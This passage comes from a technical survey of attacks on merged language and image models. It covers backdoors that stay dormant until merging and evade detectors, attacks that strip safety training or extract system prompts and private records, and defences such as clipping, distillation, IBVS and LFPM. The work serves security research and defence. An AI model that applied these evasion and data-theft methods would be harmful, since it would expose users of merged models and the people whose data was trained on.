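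Arora and colleagues used this dilution as a defence in 2024. At full strength, however, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time in merges of up to seven models. The seven-model merge also complied with 92.5% of requests without the trigger, so its safety training had collapsed. Chen and colleagues suspect that interference between the task vectors caused the collapse. Every merge in that test included the attacker's model, so it is unclear whether the other six alone would have had the same effect.

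### Which tests lose their value

Testing a contributed model with harmful requests is unlikely to reveal these attacks, because the backdoor is dormant until the model is merged. Even a tester who knew SMOKE's trigger would have seen only refusals before the merge.

Backdoor detectors also often fail to catch these attacks before merging. Wang and colleagues report that even the best-informed detectors found nothing abnormal in MergeBackdoor's models before merging. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, which checks how an input changes the model's response to a harmful probe, on the SMOKE models. Its AUC for recognising triggered inputs was 0.50 to 0.57 before merging, close to guessing, and 0.94 to 1.00 after merging. ConfGuard, which looks for runs of unusually confident tokens, caught no triggered inputs before merging but worked well afterwards.

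Inspecting the weights did not clearly separate safe adapters from dangerous ones either. Ding applied SafeLoRA, a defence that compares an adapter's changes with a weight direction associated with safety. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a benign adapter and an openly harmful one, and the gap between those two was small.

Some checks before merging are still useful. Comparing a contributed model with its original would have exposed the weaker TrojanMerge models. Slightly altering a model may also reveal a dormant backdoor by activating it. When Chen and colleagues stored the SMOKE version of Llama at 8-bit precision, it complied with 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it. They don't report the same test on an untampered Llama, so it is unclear how much of this compliance came from the attack. A short round of safety training also activated the backdoor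 in Qwen, but light training on ordinary instructions left the one in Llama dormant. Finding nothing after one such alteration is therefore little evidence that a model is safe.

A trial merge with a trusted model is a more direct check. It should activate SMOKE, which works with many partner models, but it would miss Ding's adapters, which are harmful only when merged with each other.

### Why the merged model needs its own test

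A hub cannot solve this by testing combinations in advance. Among 10,000 adapters there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million pairs

and about 167 billion groups of three, before anyone varies the coefficients. Ding uses this growth to argue that checking uploads one at a time cannot secure a repository. The merging party has a much easier task, because it needs to test only the combination it plans to use.

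An ordinary safety test of the merged model would be enough to detect TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA, since most harmful requests succeed without any trigger. The result applies only to the exact merge tested. The tampered Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to 20% of requests at a scaling factor of 0.4 and about 81% at 1, so anyone who raises the coefficients or adds a model has to test again.

MergeBackdoor and SMOKE are harder to catch because the merged model can behave well until someone uses the trigger. BEAT scored high on merged models, but half of the 200 test inputs contained the trigger, which a merging party would not know. A detector like BEAT has nothing to flag without triggered inputs, so it would have to keep checking users' requests after the merged model is deployed.

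## What the attacker must know, hold and control

An attacker usually knows which base model the other contributors used, but nothing else about the merge. The merging party chooses the algorithm, the coefficients and the other models, often after the attacker has uploaded their own model. The attacks differ much more in what data the attacker must already hold and what they must know about the target. The first three rows of the table cover older attacks, which involve no merge.

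| Attack | Knowledge of the models and the merge | Auxiliary data | Prior knowledge of the target | Access to the finished model | Models supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic extraction | None | None, or some web text for prompts | None for random leaks; a name or surrounding text for a chosen person | Queries, plus word probabilities for ranking | 0 |
| Privacy poisoning of pre-training data | None, but a way to plant text in the data | A few dozen invented sentences | Roughly what kind of text precedes the secret | Queries | 0 |
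| Classic backdoor | Control of the training data or the training | Examples of the task | The task | A way to put the trigger in an input | 1, or only poisoned data |
| BadMerging | Base model | Data for the attacker's own task; a few pictures of the target to attack another task | The label to aim for | A way to put the trigger in an input | 1 |
| Merge Hijacking | Base model | Public datasets | None | A way to put the trigger in an input | 1 |
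| RogueMerge | Base model and the usual range of coefficients | Data for the attacker's own task; sample prompts for some attacks | None | Queries, with the trigger for a backdoor | 1 |
| MergeBackdoor | Base model | Data for the tasks | The task | A way to put the trigger in an input | 2 or more |
| SMOKE | Base model | Harmful requests | None | Queries with the trigger | 1 |
| PhiMM | Base model | Private texts like the victim's | The text around each missing detail, or the full text for membership | Text-only queries | 1 |
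| Merger-as-a-Stealer | Base model | Questions with compliant openings | A name, and that the person is in the victim's data | Text-only queries | 1 |

An attacker who contributes a model to a merge has less information and control than one in federated learning, where several parties train one model together and exchange updates instead of data. In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker in federated learning knows the shared task and has access to the other parties' updates, which makes planting a backdoor easy. A contributor to a merge submits one finished model and cannot adjust it afterwards.

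Auxiliary data for a backdoor is easy to get because the attacker decides what the model should output. *RogueMerge* made all its backdoor examples from the attacker's own training prompts, starting from 1,000 public examples for the attack on safety training and 500 for the extraction of system prompts. Data theft targets text that only the victim has, and the attacker in *PhiMM* must already hold private records of the same kind. The attacker in *Merger-as-a-Stealer* doesn't need such records but must have learned that a particular person is in the victim's data.

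### Stealing data without knowing the names in advance

Lu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker who does not know the victims' names when building the malicious model. This attacker trained that model on questions about 200 other invented people, then asked the merged Llama-2-13B model about the people in the victim's data.

| Detail | Names known in advance | Names not known in advance |
|---|---|---|
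| Postal address | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Bitcoin address | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Phone number | 61.5% | 52.5% |
| Social security number | 38.5% | 29.5% |
| Email address | 17.0% | 36.0% |

The average over the five kinds of detail fell only from 52.9% to 49.0%. This makes sense if the malicious model creates a general tendency to comply with such requests. The attacker could therefore upload the model first and choose the targets later, but would still need a name for each question. Trying names from a telephone directory would work less well, because a model that no longer refuses may invent details about people it never learned about, and the attacker could not easily tell invented details from real ones.

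The rise for email addresses is odd, since knowing less should not help the attacker. With 200 people in each test, chance would rarely produce a gap of 19 percentage points. But the two malicious models had different training data, and retraining may change the results by about as much. If so, the drop for Bitcoin addresses may not be due to the missing names either. The attacker also kept one advantage in this test. The other 200 people came from the same collection as the victims, and the paper mentions no change to the wording that the attacker's questions shared with the victim's training data.

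### How the coefficients affect data theft

Lu and colleagues also varied the coefficients in merges of Qwen1.5-14B. In three of the tests, they merged only the victim's and the attacker's models. In the other two, they added the unmodified base model as a third, harmless model and gave it the same coefficient as the attacker's.

| Attacker's coefficient | Victim's coefficient | Third model | Postal address | Bitcoin address | Email address | Phone number | Social security number |
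|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | None | 47.5% | 33.5% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | None | 65.0% | 16.5% | 53.5% | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | None | 55.0% | 2.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% | 35.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | Base model | 35.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | Base model | 49.5% | 0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 22.0% |

When two models were merged, the extraction rates for postal and email addresses peaked at an attacker's coefficient of 0.25. Bitcoin addresses became harder to extract with each increase in the coefficient, and the rate for social security numbers hardly changed. Lu and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off in which the merged model still refuses some requests if the coefficient is too low, but forgets the victim's data and makes details up if it is too high.

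The tests with a third model support this explanation, although they are not true tests of a larger merge, because the third model is the base model. Its task vector is zero, so adding it only changes the other two coefficients. Another contributor's specialised model would add its own changes, which could interfere with both the attack and the victim's memories. The last two rows still help isolate the effect of changing the attacker's coefficient while the victim's stays the same. When the victim's was 0.80, raising the attacker's from 0.10 to 0.20 increased all five rates. When the victim's was 0.70, raising the attacker's from 0.15 to 0.30 increased four rates and left the fifth unchanged. The theft therefore weakened because the victim's model had a smaller coefficient, not because the attacker's had a larger one.

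If a is the attacker's coefficient and the two coefficients add up to 1, the chance of extracting a detail is roughly

P(detail) = C(a) × M(1 − a)

where C is the chance that the merged model agrees to answer and M is the chance that it then recalls the detail correctly. As a grows, C rises and M falls. Suppose C is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at the three attacker's coefficients of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. If M for postal addresses is 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, the products are about 48%, 64% and 54%. If M for Bitcoin addresses is 0.67, 0.2 and 0.02, they are about 34%, 16% and 2%. These values of C and M are invented to match the measured rates, but they show how one change in compliance could produce a peak for one kind of detail and a steady fall for another.

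Bitcoin addresses are probably so fragile because they are long and random. Lu and colleagues note that they mix uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits. The model has to reproduce every character, so a small drop in the probability of each correct one is enough to spoil the whole string. A social security number has only nine digits, and in these tests its extraction rate depended more on the attacker's coefficient than on the victim's.

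The best coefficient for one model may not be the best for another. With the attacker's coefficient at 0.4, Lu and colleagues still extracted 24% to 65% of the email addresses from Llama-2-13B merges in which the attacker used an expert model as cover. They warn that the attack breaks down above 0.4 or below 0.05. They also say it is consistently effective when the victim's coefficient is four to eight times the attacker's, and give 65% as the best result in that range, but that result came from a merge in which the victim's coefficient was only three times the attacker's.

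The two groups of rows may also come from different merging methods. SLERP cannot merge three models, and the 35.0% for email addresses in the first row matches the earlier SLERP result for Qwen, not the 36.5% for task arithmetic. This difference is too small to explain the main pattern, but using a single method would make the comparison cleaner.

### The merging algorithm and the size of the model

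In the PhiMM experiments, Guo and colleagues found that data extraction and membership inference were most successful when models were merged with TIES. Simple averaging, task arithmetic and DARE gave similar results to one another. One likely reason is that TIES keeps the larger of two conflicting changes intact, which could protect both the phishing behaviour and the victim's memorised text from partial cancellation. Guo and colleagues conclude that advanced merging methods leave users more exposed, but DARE is also a newer method and gave no such increase, so the results support this conclusion only for TIES.

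Larger models leaked more. Extraction and the cover skill both improved steadily with size, while membership inference began to improve only when the models reached 3 billion weights. Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise too little of their training data for the attack to distinguish it from other text. Larger models also learn to follow the phishing request better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from that of memorising more. All these models are small by current standards, and the trend gives no reason to expect larger ones to be safer.

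### How well a backdoor tolerates changes in the merge

RogueMerge's attacker trains against simulated merges, so Zhang and colleagues ran many tests on merges that the attacker had not planned for. They first varied the attacker's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4 and kept the other coefficients fixed. The attacks worked throughout this range but were slightly weaker towards the lower end. On prompts similar to the attacker's training data, a larger coefficient clearly helped the attack.

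They did not extend this test down to a coefficient of 0.1. They say merging parties rarely use a value that low because a contributed model would then add too little skill. This reason is not entirely convincing, since simple averaging of ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1, and Hitit and colleagues used the same value for TIES. SMOKE, which also relies on simulated merges, failed almost completely when its inventors averaged five models.

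The next table shows the results when the other contributors' coefficients changed and the attacker's stayed the same. Except in the default setting, Zhang and colleagues drew each of the other contributors' coefficients at random from the range shown. The attack on safety training aims to make the merged model answer harmful requests.

| Other contributors' coefficients | Backdoor | Attack on safety training |
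|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 99.3% | 74.0% |
| 0.3 (default) | 99.3% | 69.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 99.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 85.5% | 65.8% |

A merging party could weaken the backdoor by giving the other models more weight, but even at the highest weights the backdoor still worked more than four times out of five. The merged model also lost some ordinary performance at those weights, with its average score in the backdoor test falling from 132% of the base model's to 128%.

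The success rate of the attack on safety training fell from 88% to 63.8% as the merge grew to five specialised models. Replacing some of the other specialised models or changing the task for which the attacker advertised their model had hardly any effect.

Another test did not assume that the attacker knows the exact base model. The attacker built the malicious model from the original Llama-3-8B, while the other contributors started from AstroLlama, a version with further pre-training. The backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.3% to 84.3%. The attack on safety training succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% when the starting points matched, but this difference is small enough that it could be chance.

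The formula for a merge helps explain why a mismatch is not fatal. If θ₀ is the original base model, θ₁ the version that the others used, A the attacker's task vector, λ its coefficient and N the combined effect of the other vectors, then a merge that starts from θ₁ gives

θ₁ + λA + N = θ₀ + λA + (N + θ₁ − θ₀)

For the attacker, the difference between the two starting points acts as more interference, added at full strength. RogueMerge prepares the malicious model for interference from unknown directions, so it can tolerate a moderate difference. The evidence for this covers one closely related version of Llama. Continued pre-training on much more text would move θ₁ further away, and the attack would presumably fail at some distance.

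One contributed model can also carry more than one attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a single model alternately for the backdoor and for the attack on safety training. The backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the attack on safety training 65.7%. Guo and colleagues used separate phishing models for extraction and membership inference, and left combining them to future work.

### Why a thief needs the victim's model to count

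A backdoor's output comes from the attacker's own weights, and the other models in the merge can only interfere with it, so the attacker wants a large coefficient for their own model and small ones for the others. An attacker stealing data also wants enough influence to change how the merged model answers, but the stolen details come from the victim's weights, so a merge that shrinks the victim's task vector destroys those details.

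If the merging coefficients must add up to a fixed total, adding more models weakens both the attack and the merged model's recall of memorized data, which probably explains part of the decline in PhiMM's larger merges. This loss of recall doesn't affect system prompt extraction, because the prompt is in the model's input rather than its weights.

Someone who merges a model trained on private records normally wants to keep what it learned, and so has a reason to give it a large coefficient. An attacker trying to steal those records also needs that coefficient to be large, but a large value tends to hinder a backdoor attack.

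### Would a holder of private data merge a stranger's model?

PhiMM works only if a company that trains on private records also merges in a stranger's model and puts the result on a public website. A company that wants a model to do mathematics could instead fine-tune it on a public mathematics dataset, or download a specialist model from a well-known laboratory. If it kept the merged model for its own staff, an outsider could not query it.

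The evidence is better for the middle step alone. Zhang and colleagues cite Akiba and colleagues, who built a Japanese-language mathematics model by merging models that members of the Hugging Face community had fine-tuned. They chose the models for their skill in Japanese and mathematical reasoning, and an attacker would hope to have a model chosen the same way. Guo and colleagues add that many of the highest-ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, were merges. These examples make a backdoor attack plausible, since a backdoor needs no private data in the merge. They are weak evidence for data theft, because people who build models to compete in public rankings have little reason to train them on confidential records.

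Lu and colleagues say that Google and Microsoft have developed their own merging methods, and *BadMerging* adds IBM. The research papers they cite show that large companies study merging, but not that these companies combine strangers' models with models trained on customers' data.

Data theft is more plausible when several organisations agree to pool their models. In the arrangement that Lu and colleagues describe, every contributor gets access to the merged model, so the attacker does not have to search for the right website. A competitor may also know some of the victim's customers by name and hold similar records. But the organisations would know who supplied each model and could hold that contributor responsible, so the attacker runs a much greater risk than someone who uploads a model anonymously to a public hub.

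### What merging adds if the victim's weights are public

If the victim has already published the fine-tuned model, a thief gains nothing by waiting for a merge. The thief can download the weights and compare the probability the model gives each word with the base model's. They can also write the compliant opening of a reply themselves and let the model continue, or fine-tune the model on a few known details, as in *The Janus Interface*.

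The thief could even run Merger-as-a-Stealer privately and choose the coefficients. The Qwen results suggest keeping the victim's coefficient at 1 and trying several values for the malicious model's. Task arithmetic doesn't require the two to add up to 1, so the thief would avoid the loss of memorization that limits the attack in someone else's merge. The privacy attacks on merging therefore matter mainly when the victim keeps the weights secret but lets outsiders query the merged model. If outsiders can already query the unmerged model, the merge adds only the risk from what it reveals beyond older attacks. That added risk was modest for PhiMM and much larger for models trained to refuse.

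Public weights matter less for a backdoor attack, because its victims are the people who later use the merged model. An attacker who can download all the other models could merge them with the malicious one, check that the trigger works and upload the result. But users who would ignore a merge from an unknown account might trust the same weights from a developer they know. That trust is the main thing an attacker gains by getting a malicious model into someone else's merge.

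### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The success rates for all these attacks come from experiments in which researchers prepared the malicious model, ran the merge and queried the merged model themselves. They measure what can happen after someone merges an attacker's model, not how often this happens. The figures for merged models on public hubs show how many people might be exposed to such an attack, but they don't count attacks.

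Harmful code in model files on a hub would be only indirect evidence of attacks on merged models. It shows that people with bad intentions upload models, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor in the weights or prepared a model to steal another contributor's data.

Incident reports could also miss successful attacks. The owner of a merged model may never learn what a backdoor's trigger is. Data theft leaves traces only in the log of users' questions. PhiMM's requests have an unusual fixed layout, so an operator who keeps that log could search for them. Merger-as-a-Stealer's questions are short, ordinary requests for a person's address, which an operator would have trouble telling apart from a curious customer's questions.

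## Detecting and removing backdoors around a merge

A merging party can act against a backdoor when it receives the contributed models, during the merge, after the merge, or when users send queries. Acting early lets it reject or repair a single model, while waiting until after the merge lets it examine the model that people will use. By then, however, the merge has mixed the planted change with skills from the other models, and removing the change can damage those skills.

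### Inspecting the contributed models

The least demanding check compares the submitted weights with one another. It requires no data or knowledge of the trigger, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the models they built with RogueMerge. For each task vector, they computed the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the others. In the attack on safety training, the malicious vector scored 0.9634, and the honest ones ranged from 0.9625 to 0.9798. Honest task vectors are already nearly orthogonal to one another, so the malicious one doesn't stand out. Clustering the vectors also failed. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.02.

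The scanner BAIT uses a model's word probabilities to reconstruct outputs that someone may have planted, and flags the model if any of them scores above 0.85. The web address in the RogueMerge backdoor scored 0.38. Another scanner, GenLLMGuard, searches for the trigger instead, but the real one was not among its top 20 candidates. Zhang and colleagues think that training against simulated merges weakens the signal BAIT relies on.

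A defender can also send attack prompts to each contributed model and reject any that responds badly. This should catch RogueMerge's other three attacks in their standard form, which work without a trigger, so the defender sees the behaviour the attacker wants to exploit. Zhang and colleagues concede this and get round it by training the model to misbehave only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the attack success rates for these models were within 2.2 percentage points of those for clean specialists before merging, and within 3.5 points of those for a clean merge afterwards. With the trigger, the attacks worked about as well as the standard versions. The claim to evade this test therefore applies only to the versions with a trigger, while the main results for these three attacks use the standard versions.

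### Repairing a model before the merge

If inspection finds nothing, the merging party can still try to clean every contributed model. Zhang and colleagues tested three cleaning methods, as well as clipping, which limits the size of a task vector. The table gives attack success rates after merging by task arithmetic. Performance is the merged model's average score relative to the base model.

| Defence | Backdoor | Performance in the backdoor test | Instructions hidden in the input | Attack on safety training | System prompt extraction |
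|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 132% | 49.0% | 69.8% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3% | 132% | 49.0% | 58.3% | 77.3% |
| Distillation | 59.8% | 130% | 45.0% | 65.5% | 74.0% |
| Pruning | – | – | 45.0% | 63.0% | 37.3% |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 80.0% | 130% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 67.7% |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 40.5% | 123% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 68.3% |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 0% | 112% | 36.7% | 29.5% | 66.0% |
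| Clean merge without an attack | 0% | 123% | about 34% | about 15% | about 7% |

Fine-tuning, which requires clean examples of the model's advertised task, had almost no effect on the backdoor, even with longer training. One likely reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't push the model to change its response to it. Fine-tuning did somewhat weaken the attack on safety training. Zhang and colleagues explain that the clean examples altered the weights for following instructions, which lie close to those for answering harmful requests.

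In distillation, the defender trains the suspect model to imitate one that they trust, in this case a smaller Llama model with 3 billion weights. This reduced the backdoor's success by about 40% with little loss in performance. The method requires a trusted model for the same task, and a defender who already has a very good one has less reason to merge in a stranger's model.

Pruning removes the weights that matter most to an attack. The defender needs sample attack prompts to find these weights and clean data to preserve the model's skills. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction in success rates as slight, but system prompt extraction fell from 78% to 37.3% with almost no loss of performance. They did not try pruning on the backdoor, where the defender would first need to know the trigger. Yuan and colleagues report that the Merge Hijacking backdoor withstood fine-pruning, which removes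 neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also serves as a test of cleaning. To hide the backdoor in their adapted version of Merge Hijacking, they gave the model one pass of safety training before the merge. A defender could do the same with a suspect model. The table shows how often harmful requests with the trigger succeeded.

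| Contributed model | Before merging | Task arithmetic, 2 models | TIES, 2 models | DARE, 2 models | Task arithmetic, 3 models | TIES, 3 models | DARE, 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untreated | 90.8% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 6.7% | 91.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama, after safety training | 48.3% | 46.7% | 25.0% | 21.6% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Gemma, untreated | 90.8% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 0.8% | 91.7% | 0% |
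| Gemma, after safety training | 35.0% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 1.7% |

Safety training before the merge cut the backdoor's success rate by about half or more in every two-model merge, but never removed the backdoor. Under task arithmetic and DARE, adding a third model lowered it more than the training did, which fits Arora and colleagues' proposal to clean models by merging them. Under TIES, however, a backdoor without safety training still worked in more than nine out of ten attempts, even with three models. In the version of TIES that Chen and colleagues describe, a large planted change to a weight can stay at full strength if the other models barely changed that weight or changed it in the opposite direction, so merging with TIES probably won't dilute a backdoor much.

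This kind of cleaning is less suited to a dormant backdoor. Before the merge, a SMOKE model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, so safety training has hardly any errors to correct. In one case, the training activated the backdoor. After the merge, the backdoor is active and training could act on it directly, but the defender would need examples that contain the trigger or something close to it.

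### Limiting each model's influence during the merge

Norm clipping comes from federated learning, where it stops one participant's update from dominating the rest. If |A| is the length of task vector A and C is the limit, then

clipped vector = A × min(1, C / |A|)

A vector twice as long as the limit C shrinks to half its size, and vectors within the limit stay as they are. Halving the attacker's vector has the same effect as halving its merging coefficient. The defender needs only the weights and a value for C.

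With a clipping limit of 1.0, the success rate of the RogueMerge backdoor fell to 40.5% and the merged model's performance fell from 132% to 123%. Zhang and colleagues consider this loss prohibitive. But a clean merge without clipping also scored 123%, so the defender lost only the extra performance that the attacker's training had added. A limit of 0.5 removed the backdoor completely but left the model 11 points below the clean merge, though still better than the base model. To measure the loss properly, one would also have to clip a clean merge, since a limit that applies to every contributor may shrink the task vectors of honest ones too.

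Clipping was less useful against the other attacks. Even with clipping at 0.5, the merged model revealed its system prompt 66% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also describe the attack with hidden instructions as largely unaffected. But clipping reduced how often the model followed those instructions from 49% to 36.7%, and a clean merge already followed them about 34% of the time, so clipping removed most of the increase caused by the attack.

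Other methods change the merging algorithm itself. According to *Backdoor Vectors*, DAM, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to keep the merged weights in a subspace that is less open to attack. *Backdoor Vectors* also mentions a method from the same year that uses conflicts between task vectors to neutralise backdoors.

### Subtracting a backdoor that the defender planted

*Backdoor Vectors* treats an attack as a task vector of its own:

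backdoor vector = backdoored model − clean model fine-tuned for the same task

LoBAM uses the same subtraction to build its attack. Adding the resulting vector to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from the backdoored model weakens the backdoor. A defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, so the defense relies on a different vector being similar enough.

Backdoor triggers can be injected or inherent. An injected trigger, such as a white square, has no effect on the base model and works only because the attacker trained a model to react to it. An inherent trigger, like the optimised patch in BadMerging, exploits a weakness that the base model already had. In merges of only clean models, inherent triggers still changed the output, but injected ones did not. When the clean models had learned different tasks, adding more of them did not weaken the inherent triggers. Rejecting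 every malicious contribution would therefore not make such a merge safe, because anyone can download the base model and search it for weaknesses.

If inherent triggers exploit the same weaknesses, their backdoor vectors should resemble one another. The average cosine similarity between BadMerging vectors was 0.60 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet100, compared with 0.39 and 0.47 between BadNets vectors. Between the two kinds of attack it was 0.50 and 0.67. Part of this similarity could be an artefact. If two backdoor vectors were computed by subtracting the same clean model, they share that model's random variation, which alone could give a similarity of about 0.5 even for unrelated backdoors. The higher values for BadMerging are harder to explain this way.

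In Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS), the defender chooses a simple trigger and fine-tunes two copies of the base model on any image dataset, one with the trigger and one without. Subtracting the clean copy from the backdoored copy gives a backdoor vector (BV), and the defender subtracts a multiple of this vector from the merged model. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger, target label or training data.

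The researchers tested IBVS on merges of one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task. They also tried a stronger attack, which subtracts different clean models from one backdoored model to get several backdoor vectors, adds the vectors, and keeps only the weights that have the same sign in all of them. The table gives success rates when the defender subtracts half of the defensive vector.

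| Backdoor vectors in the attack | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, IBVS | ImageNet100, no defence | ImageNet100, IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BadMerging) | 27.3% | 11.1% | 84.0% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 26.2% | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 47.1% | 99.7% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 64.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The defence helped most where dilution had already weakened the backdoor and did almost nothing against the strongest attack on ImageNet100.

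Geometry helps explain why subtraction is only a partial remedy. If the attacker's and defender's vectors have a cosine similarity of c, subtracting even the best multiple of the defender's vector leaves a remainder √(1 − c²) times as long as the attacker's vector. That is about 86% of the original length for a similarity of 0.50, and about 75% for 0.67. The remainder may matter more or less than its length suggests, but it can easily be enough for a strong backdoor. The researchers describe IBVS as a simple baseline for later work, not a final solution.

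### Training an antidote for the merged model

*From Parameters to Feature Space* introduced Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM) in June 2026. LFPM also adds a defensive task vector, but trains it for the particular merged model. The defender needs the base model as a clean reference and a set of labelled images (the researchers used 10,000 from ImageNet), but doesn't need to know the trigger or which contributor planted it.

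The method first divides CLIP's image features into a part that identifies the class and a part that the classifier can do without. The researchers argue that any change to an image that leaves its meaning intact must show up in the second part.

The defender then trains a pattern, added to images, to stand in for the unknown trigger. The pattern must move the second part of the merged model's features as far as possible, and move the features of different images towards the same place, because real triggers pull features into a tight cluster. It must also leave the first part of the base model's features unchanged, so that a dog with the pattern still counts as a dog.

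To remove the backdoor, the defender then trains an antidote, a model that learns to give the right label with or without the pattern. During training, the defender mixes the antidote's features with those of the merged model and adjusts the pattern within a set limit to cause as many errors as possible. The antidote is trained to keep the mixture's answers correct despite the adjusted pattern. BadMerging's attacker also trains on mixed features, but does so to make a backdoor work at every merging coefficient.

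Finally, the defender merges the two:

cleaned model = base model + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × antidote's task vector

Mixing features instead of weights during training saves computation, but it works only if the two give similar results. The researchers derive a bound on the difference:

error ≤ ½ × α(1 − α) × H × d²

Here d is the distance between the two models' weights, and H measures how sharply the features curve along the line between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible error, which is largest for an equal mix.

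They tested LFPM on merges of six image classifiers in which the attacker's target class was one of the car models. For comparison, they retested IBVS and three general defences. SAU trains a model to resist adversarial examples, while SAM and PAM look for weights at which small shifts do little harm. The last two columns show results for an attack the researchers designed to get past LFPM.

| Defence | BadMerging, ASR | BadMerging, accuracy | LoBAM, ASR | LoBAM, accuracy | Adapted attack, ASR | Adapted attack, accuracy |
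|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% | over 99.9% | 62.7% |
| IBVS | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% | 80.1% | 44.0% |
| SAU | 63.0% | 47.0% | 7.3% | 49.2% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 40.6% | 3.2% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 3.1% | 52.2% | 18.1% | 49.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% | 2.4% | 57.1% |

LFPM clearly did best against BadMerging, but SAM and PAM did about as well as LFPM against LoBAM. LFPM also reduced the trigger's side effects on the other five tasks, from 69.6% of predictions changed to about 12%.

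In the BadMerging test, accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on average. It hardly changed on CIFAR-100 and pet breeds, but it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. A likely reason is that ImageNet has many photographs of animals and everyday objects, but the antidote can learn little from it about satellite images or German road signs. A merging party with unusual tasks would probably need images from those tasks to keep the loss small.

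IBVS did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. It lowered accuracy by about 21 points, compared with less than one in the earlier tests, and still left BadMerging with a 64.2% success rate. This test merged models for six separate tasks instead of ten models for one task, and the outcome also depends on how much of the defensive vector the defender subtracts. Neither set of results shows how IBVS would perform at its best setting in the other group's test.

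### Checking queries after deployment

Defences that act at query time don't change the weights, so they can't directly damage the model's skills, but they add computation and may interfere with harmless requests. Paraphrasing rewrites each prompt to try to remove the trigger. CleanGen compares the model's word probabilities with those of a second model, which must not have the same backdoor, and replaces suspicious words. Yuan and colleagues report that the Merge Hijacking attack withstood both defences.

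BEAT, which recognised SMOKE's trigger well in merged models, adds the user's input to a harmful test question. If the input contains a trigger, the model complies instead of refusing. The operator needs the model's output probabilities but doesn't need to know the trigger. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, BEAT also scored an AUC of 0.71 on the untouched Gemma base model and 0.75 on the Qwen one. Neither model had a backdoor, so an unusual phrase alone makes triggered inputs somewhat easier to recognise. All 200 test inputs were harmful requests, so the tests provide little evidence of how often BEAT would raise false alarms on ordinary questions.

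BEAT relies on the model refusing harmful requests when there is no trigger. The version of Merge Hijacking without safety training complied with about 60% of such requests even before merging, so BEAT did poorly on these models, with an AUC below 0.4. ConfGuard, which looks for unusually confident runs of words, did well on them, with F1 scores of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Gemma. (F1 combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) An operator who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would therefore do better to run both detectors.

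Zhang and colleagues left query-time filters out of their tests of RogueMerge. They argue that such filters target harmful prompts and answers in general, and that an attacker can combine a malicious model with prompts designed to get past them. This argument is reasonable for requests that get around safety training, since attackers can reword them freely, but it is weaker for the backdoor, which always outputs the same web address. An operator who blocked unfamiliar links would stop many attacks of that kind without finding the trigger.

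### Image classifiers and attackers who adapt

The two purpose-built defences with the most detailed results, IBVS and LFPM, have been tested only on image classifiers. IBVS could in principle transfer to language models, because a defender can subtract weights in any network. However, text backdoors may not have much in common with each other, and the evidence for shared weaknesses comes from patches on images. LFPM would need more changes because, like BadMerging's interpolation loss, it relies on CLIP's fixed class names, which language models lack.

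LFPM is also one of the few defences that researchers have tested against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker makes the features of triggered images resemble those of genuine images of the target class, so that the two parts of the features are harder to separate, and also trains on mixtures of features from triggered and clean images. LFPM's failure rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.4%, but the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence. A more demanding test would let an independent attacker run LFPM repeatedly while training the malicious model and keep only the changes that survive it.

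Zhang and colleagues tested the repairs and clipping against an easier attack, because RogueMerge simulated merges during training but not these defences. They describe the fine-tuning and distillation results as a baseline without any adaptation. An attacker who expected clipping could keep the malicious task vector below the likely limit from the start, and one who expected distillation could include it in the simulation. The success rates of 40.5% after clipping and 59.8% after distillation therefore probably underestimate what a prepared attacker could achieve.

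## Protecting personal data in a merged model

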